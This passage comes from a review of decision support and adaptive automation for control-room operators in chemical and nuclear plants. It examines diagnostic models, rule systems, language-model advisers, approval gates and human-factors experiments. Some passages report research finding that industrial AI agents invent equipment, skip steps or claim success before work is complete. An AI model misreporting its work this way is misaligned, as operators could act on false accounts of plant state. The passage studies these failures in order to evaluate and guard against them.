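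But the operator now has to choose a value between 4 and 7, and 7 is 75% more than 4. The system's advice is vaguest when its two models disagree. The check also assumes that the diagram is right, so if the interval is wrong, the check will reject a correct proposal of 8.2. It also can't catch an error inside the interval, such as a proposal of 4.1 when the tank needs 6.5.

Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The agent learned in a simulation of the same process that the diagram's equations describe, and both models use the same plant readings. If a sensor is wrong, both may be wrong in the same direction.

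### When the first diagnosis is wrong

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails. At first this looks the same as the previous fault because automatic control is on and the flow is low, so the diagram wrongly attributes the problem to the control valve. When it evaluates the plant again ten seconds later, the flow still doesn't match the set point, so it changes its diagnosis to a failure of the main supply and recommends the backup. In the invented table, this is the change from the fourth column to the fifth.

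During the two minutes the backup takes to start, the flow is only 0 to 1.5 cubic metres per hour. A learning agent supplies the exact pump power to use in this period, and the system recommends returning the pump to automatic control once the pressure has recovered.

The wrong diagnosis probably does little harm here, because an operator can easily undo a switch to manual control and the flow soon shows that the valve was not the cause. It would do more harm if the first recommendation were to shut down part of the plant, or if the readings took ten minutes to respond. An operator might also read the first recommendation, turn to another alarm and miss the change.

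In the third scenario, the temperature control failure described earlier, the system's first advice doesn't work either. The system advises the operator to call the supervisor only after a new cooling water setting has failed, and then recommends cooling settings for the reactor. An aid that can detect a problem nobody can fix from the control room is useful, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues built a smaller model specifically for this scenario because they considered modelling the entire process infeasible within their project. The volunteers who later tried the system faced only faults that it was designed to handle.

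### Faults outside the model and bad sensors

The invented table has no column for a broken flow gauge. If the gauge reads low while the real flow is normal, the model still divides 100% of the probability among the faults it includes, so the system could recommend more nitrogen for a tank that already has enough. The pressure reading might reveal the contradiction, but only if the model allows for a faulty gauge.

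*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant in which one possible fault makes the reactor's pressure gauge read 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, so a controller that brings the reading back to 3.0 would raise the real pressure to 4.2. That is above the 4.0 bar limit at which the protective system stops the heating and vents gas. An adviser that relies only on this gauge would not detect the problem, because a reading of 3.0 is normal. The protective system can still respond because the simulation gives it the true pressure.

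Coarse intervals are another weakness of the influence diagram. Narrower intervals would make the advice more precise, but the probability tables would grow quickly. If pressure, mass and volume have ten intervals each, the table for pressure has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 entries. With twenty intervals each, it has 8,000, and adding another input with twenty intervals would raise that to 160,000. The diagram also has to repeat the calculation for ten time steps. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that a detailed diagram of a whole plant would take a long time to build, while a more general one might give only generic advice.

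### Rules for a nuclear emergency

A simpler approach is to program the written procedures as rules. Kang and Lee (2022), in *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses*, do this for the first stage of a nuclear emergency, when operators check the plant's safety functions and identify the accident. With paper procedures, operators make these checks in order. Their emergency guidance intelligent system (EGIS) compares all the relevant readings with their limits at the same time and shows only the tasks that need doing.

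For example, EGIS shows operators the task of stopping the reactor coolant pumps when at least one safety injection pump is running and the pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure, is below 97 kilograms per square centimetre. A second part of the system traces the consequences of a failure. If a charging pump fails, it traces how reduced water injection affects the amount of water in the reactor and then the cooling of the core. A neural network diagnoses the type of accident.

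Kang and Lee ran four simulated accidents in which the written procedure called for 71 checks. EGIS reduced these to between zero and three. In one case, the tank that supplies the injection pumps was 38% full. At 37.5%, valves close automatically and stop the injection. EGIS identified the danger, although the written procedure does not include a check of this tank. Kang and Lee acknowledge that comparing the number of checks is incomplete, because the checks also help operators understand the overall state of the plant.

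EGIS also saved time in experiments with students. In *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024), eight participants using EGIS completed the initial response in an average of 2 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 21 seconds for nine participants using paper procedures. The EGIS group omitted one task and misdiagnosed no accidents, while the paper group omitted five tasks and two of its members misdiagnosed the accident. But participants worried that the system could reduce their awareness of the overall situation.

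A later version covers more of the emergency. *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* tested it with seven graduate students, who took an average of 24 minutes 8 seconds with paper procedures and 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS. They made eight errors with paper and none with EGIS, but the experimenters could observe only six steps per run with EGIS, compared with 36 with paper. On those six steps, the students made two errors in 42 attempts with paper, which is too few to show that EGIS reduces errors. The test excluded diagnosis because this version assumes that a separate AI model diagnoses the emergency reliably.

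Rules fail in situations their writers did not anticipate. They can also be sensitive to small sensor errors. If the true pressure is 96 and the gauge reads 98, the task of stopping the coolant pumps will not appear. In 2022, Kang and Lee argued that such omissions would matter little because later procedures repeat the safety-critical tasks. The newer version weakens this argument by removing some of that repetition. It replaces many of the later procedures too, and it merges repeated tasks into single blocks to save operators time.

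### Language models as advisers

Large language models can read alarm lists, manuals and operators' questions, so engineers do not have to write a rule or equation for every situation. An early example is *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o advised on starting up a test rig. It recommended changes in steps of 5% with pauses of 30 seconds, and flagged impossible sensor readings such as negative flow rates. The start-up was a single planned procedure, so it is only weak evidence of how the adviser would handle an emergency.

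More recent models can answer difficult technical questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) compares 29 language models on choosing a maintenance action after a monitoring rule has detected a problem. The best models correctly answered 10 of 12 questions that no one on a panel of engineering practitioners had got right. But the questions were multiple choice, so the right action was already listed, and maintenance usually leaves time to check it.

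General test scores are also unreliable for choosing a model for emergencies. *DisastQA* (2026) found that models' rankings on questions about disaster response differed considerably from their rankings on a general knowledge benchmark. An emergency agency would therefore need to test models on the kinds of questions it deals with.

In one natural design, a specialised tool analyses the sensor data and a language model combines the tool's diagnosis with other information. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested this design with seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant by choosing one of six classes, first alone and then with the prediction of a simple statistical classifier.

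| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the classifier's prediction | 77.43% |
| Classifier alone | 83.33% |
| Always choosing the right source when one was right | 92.76% |

The classifier helped the language models, but the combination was still worse than the classifier alone. The models mostly erred by sticking to their own diagnosis. They failed to correct themselves in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right, but adopted the classifier's wrong answer in just 15 of the 99 cases where only they were right. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not close the gap, and more reasoning effort did not clearly close it.

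Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough errors for the two sources to complement each other, so the exact figures would differ with another tool. Even so, a plant that already has a good diagnostic tool should compare any new adviser with that tool, not just with a language model working alone. It may also be best to show the operator the tool's original diagnosis.

### Judging the action as well as the diagnosis

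Language models can also invent equipment or skip steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) lists both among the kinds of error it distinguishes in industrial AI agents, along with claims of success before the work is complete. An operator in a hurry could easily miss a skipped step in a fluent set of instructions. *From Detection to Action* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving the model a map of the plant and restricting it to actions that the plant supports. This should prevent references to equipment that does not exist, but the model can still choose the wrong valve.

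Tests that check only the final answer may miss such problems. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) asks AI agents to find pairs of failures that would overload a simulated power grid, and a hidden program recalculates whether their results are physically valid. The agents differed in whether they found the worst cases, whether they repeated checks unnecessarily, and how they handled the required report.

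Even a correct diagnosis can lead to bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of reactor cooling but recommends an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework checks whether the evidence supports the action, whether the adviser has the authority to recommend it, whether the action follows procedure and what its physical consequences would be. Good results on some checks cannot make up for failing another. The framework also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid advice, so a model does not have to recommend a repair when its evidence is poor.

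Vyas and Mercangöz compared several ways of checking a language model's actions in a simulated plant with 20 fault scenarios. Their system carries out the actions itself instead of advising an operator, but advice needs the same kind of check. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios. With checks, three of the four models they tested reduced this to between five and eight.

The fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, shows that the type of check matters. It had 13 stops without a check, seven when fixed rules tested whether each action was permissible, and 15 when a language model judged the actions instead. The increase from 13 to 15 could be chance, but there is no sign that the language model's check helped.

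All four models are small, and stronger ones might do better. But the simulation paused while the models decided, so slow answers were not penalized. In a real emergency, the pressure would keep changing while the model worked.

In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated would have prevented the plant from stopping. An adviser that always recommends a repair would waste the operator's time in these cases. An early recommendation to escalate would be more useful because the operator would still have time to prepare for a controlled shutdown.

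## Deciding when to step in and how much help to give

An aid that diagnoses the problem correctly can still do harm if it interrupts at a bad moment or gives more help than the operator can check. In the nitrogen failure, a message that covers the screen while the operator is typing a pump setting may cause a slip, but showing it two minutes later may be too late. An adaptive aid therefore needs a rule for when to change its help and a set of changes to choose from.

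### What can trigger a change

The table lists five kinds of trigger, with examples from a control room.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The reactor shuts down | Assumes that the event burdens every crew equally |
| Falling performance | Three alarms go unanswered | Performance has to suffer first |
| Physiological threshold | Pulse and pupil size rise far above the baseline | The signals change quickly, and for unrelated reasons |
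| Model's prediction | A simulation shows the operator running out of time | The model may not fit this operator |
| Operator's request | The operator presses a key to see a recommendation | Asking takes effort when there is least to spare |

Critical events are the simplest trigger. O'Hara and Higgins describe the 2016 plans of NuScale Power, an American designer of small reactors. Under these plans, when a reactor trips, the alarm system silences the alarms and the large overview display switches to information about that kind of trip. The system does not monitor the crew, because the designers assume that a trip makes any crew busy. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor trip but poor for a minor fault, which a veteran may handle without strain.

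Triggering help when performance falls is closer to what the designer cares about. In a 2009 experiment described by O'Hara and Higgins, Parasuraman and colleagues had students supervise several unmanned vehicles. Some had target-recognition software throughout, while others got it only when they began to miss changes on a map. The second group noticed more changes and reported lower workload. But in an emergency, help that starts only after a missed action may come too late.

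Body signals could in principle reveal trouble before performance drops. But they are also the trigger most prone to the false alerts described earlier, which is a reason to combine them with another trigger, such as an alarm flood. O'Hara and Higgins think combinations are promising but found too little research to recommend a particular one.

### What the aid can change

Once triggered, an aid can filter information, such as by hiding minor alarms, or highlight the reading that matters. It can deliver a message now or hold it until the operator finishes a step. It can also make its advice more direct, moving from "nitrogen supply may have failed" to "switch to the backup supply now". At the highest level of help, it can prepare the switch and carry it out when the operator approves.

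If the trigger is wrong, highlighting still leaves every reading on the screen, but hiding an alarm may mean the operator never notices it.

Some evidence also suggests that adaptive help suits certain tasks better than others. In a 2005 study by Kaber and colleagues, students cleared simulated aircraft for landing and watched a gauge whenever they had attention to spare. When they neglected the gauge, automation took over part of the main task. According to O'Hara and Higgins, this worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysing information and making decisions. Decision support mostly helps with analysis and decisions, so the result is a reason to try adaptive displays before adaptive recommendations, although one experiment with students is not conclusive.

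In a 2013 study by Taylor and colleagues, adaptive help improved performance when it matched the demands of the task. Mismatched help was much less effective and sometimes increased workload. A system therefore needs to identify what is overloading the operator as well as measure the overload, because an operator overloaded by radio calls gains little from a better diagnosis of the tank.

### A ladder of interventions

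Abbas and colleagues, whose model of operator failure appeared earlier, propose a ladder of five interventions, which they have not yet tried live:

1. a training aid
2. advice to the operator
3. advice to the supervisor
4. checks on the operator's actions
5. automatic control after confirmation.

In the nitrogen failure, the training aid might replay a trainee's run and mark the minute when recovery became unlikely. Advice to the operator would identify the backup supply. Advice to the supervisor does not interrupt an operator who is already struggling, but the supervisor then has to judge whether to step in, and may be busy too. A check might flag a questionable pump setting before it takes effect. At the last level of help, the software would switch the supply once a person confirmed.

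The checks on the fourth rung could catch an operator's failure to take a necessary action or an attempt to take a wrong one. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, whose work O'Hara and Higgins summarise, distinguish these two errors and suggest that operators will accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Wrongly blocking an action is also worse than giving an unnecessary warning, because the operator may have a good reason for the action that the software does not account for.

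Higher levels of intervention need more accurate models. A false prediction harms nobody in training, but at the highest level it would show a confirmation request to an operator who was coping.

### Thresholds, delays and switching back and forth

A trigger based on a measurement needs a threshold, and the measurement can hover around it. Suppose an aid estimates workload on a scale of 0 to 100 every ten seconds and hides minor alarms when the estimate is high. The table uses invented numbers to compare three rules.

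| Time (seconds) | Estimated workload | On at 70, off below 70 | On at 70, off below 60 | On after two readings of 70 or more, off below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | Off | Off | Off |
| 10 | 71 | On | On | Off |
| 20 | 69 | Off | On | Off |
| 30 | 72 | On | On | Off |
| 40 | 68 | Off | On | Off |
| 50 | 73 | On | On | Off |
| 60 | 78 | On | On | On |
| 70 | 69 | Off | On | On |
| 80 | 71 | On | On | On |
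| 90 | 58 | Off | Off | Off |

With a single threshold, the help changes eight times in 90 seconds, so the minor alarms disappear and return four times. With separate thresholds for turning help on and off, it changes twice. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. The drawback is that help continues for a while after the operator may have stopped needing it.

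Separate thresholds also solve the problem that effective help lowers the workload that triggered it. Suppose the workload estimate is 71 without help and 12 points lower with it. The estimate falls to 59, the help stops, the estimate returns to 71, and the cycle repeats. A gap of ten points is too small to prevent this, so the help would need to stay on until the estimate fell below, say, 55. Designers therefore have to know how much the help lowers the estimate before they can set the lower threshold.

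The last column of the table adds a delay. Taylor and colleagues recommend a slight one so that the aid does not respond to a brief spike. In this example, the delay means help starts 50 seconds later. If a classifier needs a full minute of data for each estimate, waiting for two high estimates in a row would take about two minutes, which is about half the time available if the tank reaches its pressure limit in four minutes.

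O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how to choose thresholds, and none that established how long a level of help should last. They suggest borrowing methods used to manage "chattering" alarms, which go on and off repeatedly because a reading hovers near its limit.

Switching between levels of help is also disruptive in itself. When Di Nocera and colleagues changed the level of automation while students played Tetris, the change disrupted the students' thinking whether it gave them more help or less. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so some may have come at bad moments. But Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching harmed performance when people were already very busy, even though the help adapted to the task.

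Operators may also fail to notice when the level of help changes. O'Hara and Higgins review research on aircraft cockpits showing that pilots often miss changes of mode in their automation. An operator who misses a change may think the aid is hiding minor alarms when there are none, or think there are none when the aid is hiding them. The obvious remedy is to display the current level clearly at all times, and having few levels makes it easier to remember what each one does.

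### Interruptions and etiquette

Even useful advice interrupts operators. O'Hara and Higgins cite research in which prompts added to workload when they came too quickly and left people without information they needed when they came too rarely. Letting operators control the pace helped.

Software can also control the pace of incoming messages. Dorneich and colleagues tested a message scheduler in simulated army missions, with about three to eight messages a minute. When brain and heart signals indicated high workload, the scheduler let only urgent messages through on the communications equipment and sent the rest to a computer as text. Participants did better on the priority tasks but knew less about the others. The researchers considered this acceptable. In a plant, that would depend on whether the messages sent as text were really minor, since small leaks and sensor faults can be early signs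 of a larger problem.

Human factors researchers use the word "etiquette" for behaviours that make a machine tolerable to work with, such as waiting for a suitable moment. The best-known set of rules in the review comes from Miller and Funk, who worked on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive assistant for military helicopters. They observed that crews spent about a third of their time discussing who was doing what, what they intended and what they thought was happening. Miller and Funk therefore built a small four-button display that showed the software's assumptions about the mission and current tasks and let pilots correct them.

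Eight pilots flew simulated missions with and without the display. Most found it very useful and reported lower workload, but they did not rate their own performance higher. Self-reported ratings from so few pilots do not show that the display made flights safer.

Miller and Funk drew twelve rules from this experience. Several apply directly to an emergency aid, which should make its errors very easy to override, avoid repeating a mistake or telling people what they already know, explain what it is doing and why, and interrupt only when the matter is important enough. Their first rule is to make "many, many correct interaction moves for every error". The overload detector in the earlier example, with five false alerts for every correct one, would badly break this rule if each alert produced a visible change.

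### NuHF-Claw: a gate that requires approval

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Tsinghua University for nuclear control rooms. The system predicts how likely the operator is to make a mistake, rather than relying on body signals, and limits what the software may do based on that prediction.

The system first diagnoses the event from plant data and maps the written procedure onto the sequence of screens and buttons the operator will need. One task in the shutdown procedure takes eleven consecutive interactions. A simulated operator then works through the sequence. The simulation uses ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that includes visual search, memory and hand movements. A language model writes the simulation code for each case.

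The simulation yields an estimate of how long the task will take. Real times vary, so Xiao and colleagues assume a lognormal distribution with a spread of σ = 0.28, a value recommended in NRC guidance. If the time available is fixed, the probability of running out of time is

Pₜ = 1 − Φ( ln(T_available / T_median) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the median is 6 minutes and the plant allows 8, the probability is about 15%. With 10 minutes available it falls to about 3%.

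A second estimate, P_c, is the probability of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, however much time is available. A language model produces this estimate by using an NRC method for analysing human error to rate conditions such as scenario complexity. A Bayesian network combines the two estimates. In the simplest case, the two kinds of failure are independent, and a Pₜ of 15% and a P_c of 2% give a combined failure probability of 1 − 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 17%.

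The result goes to a "safety gate". At low risk, the software may give minor help with finding the right screen. Above a threshold, it may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and a person must approve the actions. Xiao and colleagues do not give a value for the threshold.

This reverses the usual approach to adaptive automation, in which the machine does more as the operator's workload rises. It protects against made-up steps in a language model's output and keeps the decision with a person. But the gate requires approval when the operator is most likely to make a mistake, and an overloaded operator may approve without checking. The gate would be safer if the approval request went to a supervisor, as on the third rung of the ladder in Abbas and colleagues.

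Speed is another difficulty, because estimating P_c can take up to 150 seconds, longer than the two minutes the backup nitrogen supply takes to start. Xiao and colleagues list faster processing as future work. The simulated operator also represents a typical person following the procedure, not the one on shift. The researchers plan to add eye tracking and EEG to adjust it to the actual operator.

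Xiao and colleagues validated the simulated operator with three graduate students in nuclear science, not practising operators. Each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on shutdown procedures in a full-scale simulator, with a bonus for speed. Xiao and colleagues later refer to data from six participants without explaining the difference. They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' cursor movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. This small test provides little evidence about emergencies.

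The students also did not work with the system's advice. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that the experiment shows NuHF-Claw constraining unsafe recommendations, but their results contain no example of the gate restricting a recommendation. Trials with active control room crews are still to come.

### Experiments in which the help changed live

An experiment that aims to show that adapting to the operator is useful has to separate the effect of the help's timing from the effect of the help itself. Many studies compare adaptive help with no help, so any benefit might come from having help at all. O'Hara and Higgins make this criticism of a 2007 study by Wilson and Russell, in which help triggered by brain, heart and eye signals improved performance by 50% among people controlling four simulated drones.

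In a 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues, students performed a tracking task. One group received help when EEG showed their workload rising, a second received it on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two, so the timing of the help mattered. However, tracking is a continuous manual skill, and a sudden offer of help disturbs it much less than it might disturb someone diagnosing a fault.

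*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a test closer to decision support, in which 24 participants supervised a simulated swarm of drones searching for hostile vehicles. A live indicator rated their workload on a scale. At level 4, high workload, the software made unread messages and zones without drones flash. At level 5, overload, it also marked possible targets on the map, sent drones to empty zones and carried out some inspections itself.

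With this help, participants processed messages better (Z = 2.094, p < 0.05), detected more vehicles (Z = 3.133, p < 0.01) and followed the prescribed procedures more closely, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at level 4, but not at level 5, where the help was strongest. Rauffet suggests that people who find more targets give themselves more work, which could explain why average workload did not fall.

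Rauffet compared the results with those of an earlier experiment that used the same scenario without help. Rauffet did not randomly assign participants to the two conditions, so differences between the groups or in how the sessions ran could explain part of the result. A strict correction for the six comparisons mentioned here would also require p to be below about 0.008, which the detection result meets but the message result does not.

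Gaze is a more direct trigger for help than workload because it shows whether the operator has looked at something. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, protected a simulated convoy while supervising three drones. If a participant did not look at an important change within three seconds, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box flash. It gave no cue if the participant was already looking at the right place.

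Scores combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Overall, participants scored higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the benefit appeared only among those who did the run without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both runs.

Practice probably explains part of this pattern. If practice and cues each add a fixed amount to the score, the two effects add up for people who get the cues second and offset each other for people who get them first. A large gain in one group and almost none in the other would then mean that the effects are about equal and that the cues account for roughly half of the larger gain. Jei and colleagues note another possibility, that the cues help only people who already know the task.

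The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. Most participants (88%) said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues regard this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it also makes it harder to say how they worked. The control runs had no such cues, so the study cannot show whether tracking gaze is better than flashing every important change. The eye tracker covered only the main map, and calibration failed in two participants' runs with the cues.

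A third approach lets software learn which display suits each user state. *Context-aware Adaptive Visualizations for Critical Decision Making* (Lopez-Cardona, Masias Bruns and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard for investigating criminal networks that changes colours, shapes and sizes according to the user's EEG. Every two seconds, it classifies the activity in each frequency band as low, medium or high, using cut-offs from all participants instead of the user's own baseline. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses whether to change the display fully, partially or not at all.

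Lopez-Cardona and colleagues say that a study with 120 participants showed better performance and engagement, but they give no figures for either. The participants supplied the data for training the agents, and the paper includes no results from people using the finished live system. The researchers also found that accuracy and response time were promising indicators, which suggests that EEG may not be necessary.

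### Should the operator or the system set the level of help?

One reason to let operators control the level of automation is that they may know things the software does not, such as that a pump is about to return from maintenance. They are also not surprised by changes they make themselves. In a 2012 study by Kidwell and colleagues, students supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation than when the system adjusted it based on their performance, but their workload was also higher.

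Software that chooses the emergency procedure can slow down a crew that wants to act outside it. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a 1998 incident at the French nuclear plant Civaux 1, where computerised procedures selected the emergency procedure from the state of the plant. The crew decided to take actions that the procedure did not require, and they lost time because they had to work outside the system.

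The opposing argument is that people may not ask for help when they need it. O'Hara and Higgins note that busy operators sometimes skip the extra step of changing the automation. Operators who have misunderstood the situation may not know they need help, and in a fast emergency there may be no time to ask. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki found that a system that took over the steering prevented collisions more effectively than one that warned the driver or one that stiffened the wheel. Drivers found all three systems acceptable, but they liked the one that took over the steering least.

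Observations from the Halden project in Norway fit both arguments. Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested a prototype that automated most of a normal operating procedure, and reported high acceptance. According to Fernandes and colleagues, operators liked the help in long routine sequences and were glad that it stopped when something interfered, but they tended to take back control in more critical sequences. Perhaps they were right to trust their own judgement there. But if operators do the same in emergencies, support that needs their consent will be used least in the situations where its designers expect the greatest benefit.

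Letting both the operator and the software adjust the level of help may work better than leaving the choice to one of them. In a 2013 experiment by Li and colleagues, students moving a simulated robot arm generally did best, with lower workload, when both they and the software could change the level of help and they could override the software. They still preferred their own changes to the automatic ones, which sometimes confused them.

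Making help easier to request would also weaken the main objection to operator control. "Playbook", an interface that Miller, Parasuraman and others developed for unmanned vehicles, lets an operator choose a named plan, like a play in American football, that defines who does what. In one test, it led to more successful missions and faster completion than an interface with a single level of control, though the benefit shrank as the number of vehicles grew. An equivalent in a plant might be one button for "handle the minor alarms while I restore the nitrogen".

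Software could sensibly make small, visible and reversible changes by itself, such as highlighting a reading, but require a request or approval for anything that hides information or moves equipment. Even then, when the software or one member of a control room crew changes the level of help, the rest of the crew may not know that their own jobs have changed. Most of these experiments avoid this problem by testing one person at a time.

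## Measured effects on speed, workload and awareness

The formaldehyde-plant experiment also tested people one at a time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three ran the simulated plant without the advice system and 25 with it. The advice changed with the state of the plant but not with the state of the operator. The experiment can therefore show how advice that adapts to the emergency affects operators, but not whether adapting it to the operator would help.

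*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full study of 92 people, which included these two groups. The other participants used paper procedures, and some of these participants had no colours to show which alarms were urgent. Both groups in the advice experiment had colour-coded alarms and on-screen procedures, and the only difference was that one group also had a box that named the fault and listed the steps to take. This is a stricter test than Kang and Lee's comparison of a new aid with paper, because none of the benefit can come from moving the procedures onto a screen.

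After about 45 minutes of training, everyone faced the three faults described earlier, in the tank's pressure control, the main nitrogen supply and the temperature control. Each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes. The scenarios always ran from easiest to hardest, so differences between them may partly reflect practice or tiredness.

### Faster first actions

The table shows the average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. The first action is usually switching a control from automatic to manual. The main adjustment is a step such as setting the nitrogen valve to the right value.

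| Fault | First action, without advice | First action, with advice | Main adjustment, without advice | Main adjustment, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The advice group took its first action much sooner in the two tank scenarios (p < 0.01 in both), but the difference in the temperature scenario was not significant (p = 0.14). For the main adjustment, the difference was significant only in the nitrogen scenario. The other two p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, although the paper's text also describes the pressure result as significant.

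Nearly all the time the advice group saved came before the first action. In the nitrogen scenario, both groups then took a little over 90 seconds to reach the main adjustment. In the pressure scenario, the advice group took about 152 seconds to do this and the other group only 63, so the advice group's lead shrank from 169 seconds to 80. Perhaps people who start early feel less pressure to hurry.

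One reason for the early start is that the system could identify a fault before any alarm sounded. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that suggestions arrived early enough for researchers to ask the advice group about the situation as early as the second minute. Many other participants got their first question around the sixth. An earlier alarm with no recommendation might have provided some of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test this because no group received only an early warning.

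Individual times also varied widely around the averages. In the pressure scenario, the time to the first action with advice had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, more than the average. Some participants must have acted almost immediately, while others were probably about as slow as people without advice.

Other diagnostic aids have saved time. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used an aid to identify the right procedure in a simulated nuclear plant. The aid cut both decision time and errors by 25%, and the students reported less mental workload. Hsieh and colleagues did not measure awareness.

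### Did the plant end up safer?

The evidence that acting sooner improves the outcome is weak. Mietkiewicz and colleagues graded each participant's overall performance by how quickly the low-pressure alarm cleared, rating the fastest quarter "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the slower half "poor". The advice group did better in the pressure scenario (p < 0.01) and narrowly better in the nitrogen scenario (p = 0.05), but there was no difference in the temperature scenario (p = 1.00).

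These grades are mostly another measure of speed. They also depend on how other participants did, so someone who restored the tank safely could still get a "poor" grade. Abbas and colleagues found almost no difference between the groups in whether participants recovered the plant or in the severity of consequences such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor. They also observed that, during the alarm flood, participants with advice found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely.

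In their results section, Abbas and colleagues report a higher overall performance score for the group without advice, but in their discussion they say that the group with advice performed better. The score depends on recovery times, which were shorter with advice, so a higher score may mean worse performance, which would explain the discrepancy. They report no significance tests for the comparison between the groups, so the paper does not establish which group performed better overall.

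### Little change in reported workload

Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after each scenario. The groups did not differ significantly in overall score (p = 0.59) or in mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or perceived performance. Frustration was significantly lower with advice (p = 0.02), but with six separate ratings, one result at this level could easily arise by chance.

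Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless write in the same paper's abstract that the system can reduce cognitive workload, and in the discussion they call the reduction noticeable. Besides frustration, they cite a lower heart rate in the advice group. The heart rate comparison covered only 31 people and did not account for their normal heart rates. The difference was statistically borderline, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.09 from two tests.

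A later analysis by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, corrected for this using data from 41 participants, 20 without advice and 21 with it. For pupil size, pulse and skin temperature, they used analysis of covariance, which compares groups after allowing for each person's baseline. The skin conductance data did not meet this method's assumptions, so they divided each reading by the person's average during the breaks and used a simpler test.

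| Signal | With advice | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Smaller in all three scenarios | 0.003 |
| Pulse | Lower in all three, not significantly | 0.148 |
| Skin temperature | Higher in all three, not significantly | 0.633 |
| Skin conductance | Lower in two, higher in one, not significantly | 0.29 to 0.47 |

The reported average pulse rates differ by seven to nine beats per minute, but the paper's own statistical table implies a difference of only two or three beats once the baselines are taken into account. Most of the reported difference probably existed before the participants saw any advice.

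The only significant result was for pupil size, which had a reported average of 3.30 mm with advice and 3.63 mm without it during critical alarms in the pressure scenario. Smaller pupils are consistent with less mental effort, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the system reduces cognitive load.

That conclusion is too confident, for two reasons. First, the analysis treats about 90 readings as independent, although each person supplied up to three, so the true p-value is higher than 0.003. Second, pupils shrink in brighter light, and eye-tracking maps from Abbas and colleagues show that people with advice looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. If the box was brighter than the rest of the display, this alone would have made their pupils smaller.

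The text of the 2025 paper also conflicts with its data in places. It says pulse rises with scenario complexity, but both groups had their highest average pulse in the easiest scenario. One passage says skin conductance was higher with advice in the nitrogen scenario, but the figures show this only in the temperature scenario. The abstract describes consistent signs of lower stress across the other measures, but the skin temperature and conductance results show no consistent pattern. The conductance results also differ from the overall increase that Abbas and colleagues found in the same experiment.

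Automating more of the work does not reliably reduce workload either. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) compares how students worked through an emergency procedure at two levels from the nuclear scale, operation by consent and the more automated operation by exception.

Overall workload scores did not differ significantly (22.2 with consent and 25.4 with exception). But the students felt significantly more time pressure with exception (28.1 against 19.1), probably because the machine set the pace. They also responded about a fifth faster on a side task with exception, which suggests that they had more attention to spare even though they felt more hurried.

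Workload with consent was lower than in an earlier experiment without automation (22 against 31), but participants in the earlier experiment worked in crews of three on slightly different tasks, so automation may not explain the difference.

### Lower awareness on questions asked during the task

In the formaldehyde plant study, the advice group scored significantly lower overall (p < 0.01) on SPAM, which measures awareness through questions asked during the task. But the groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten self-rated items in SART.

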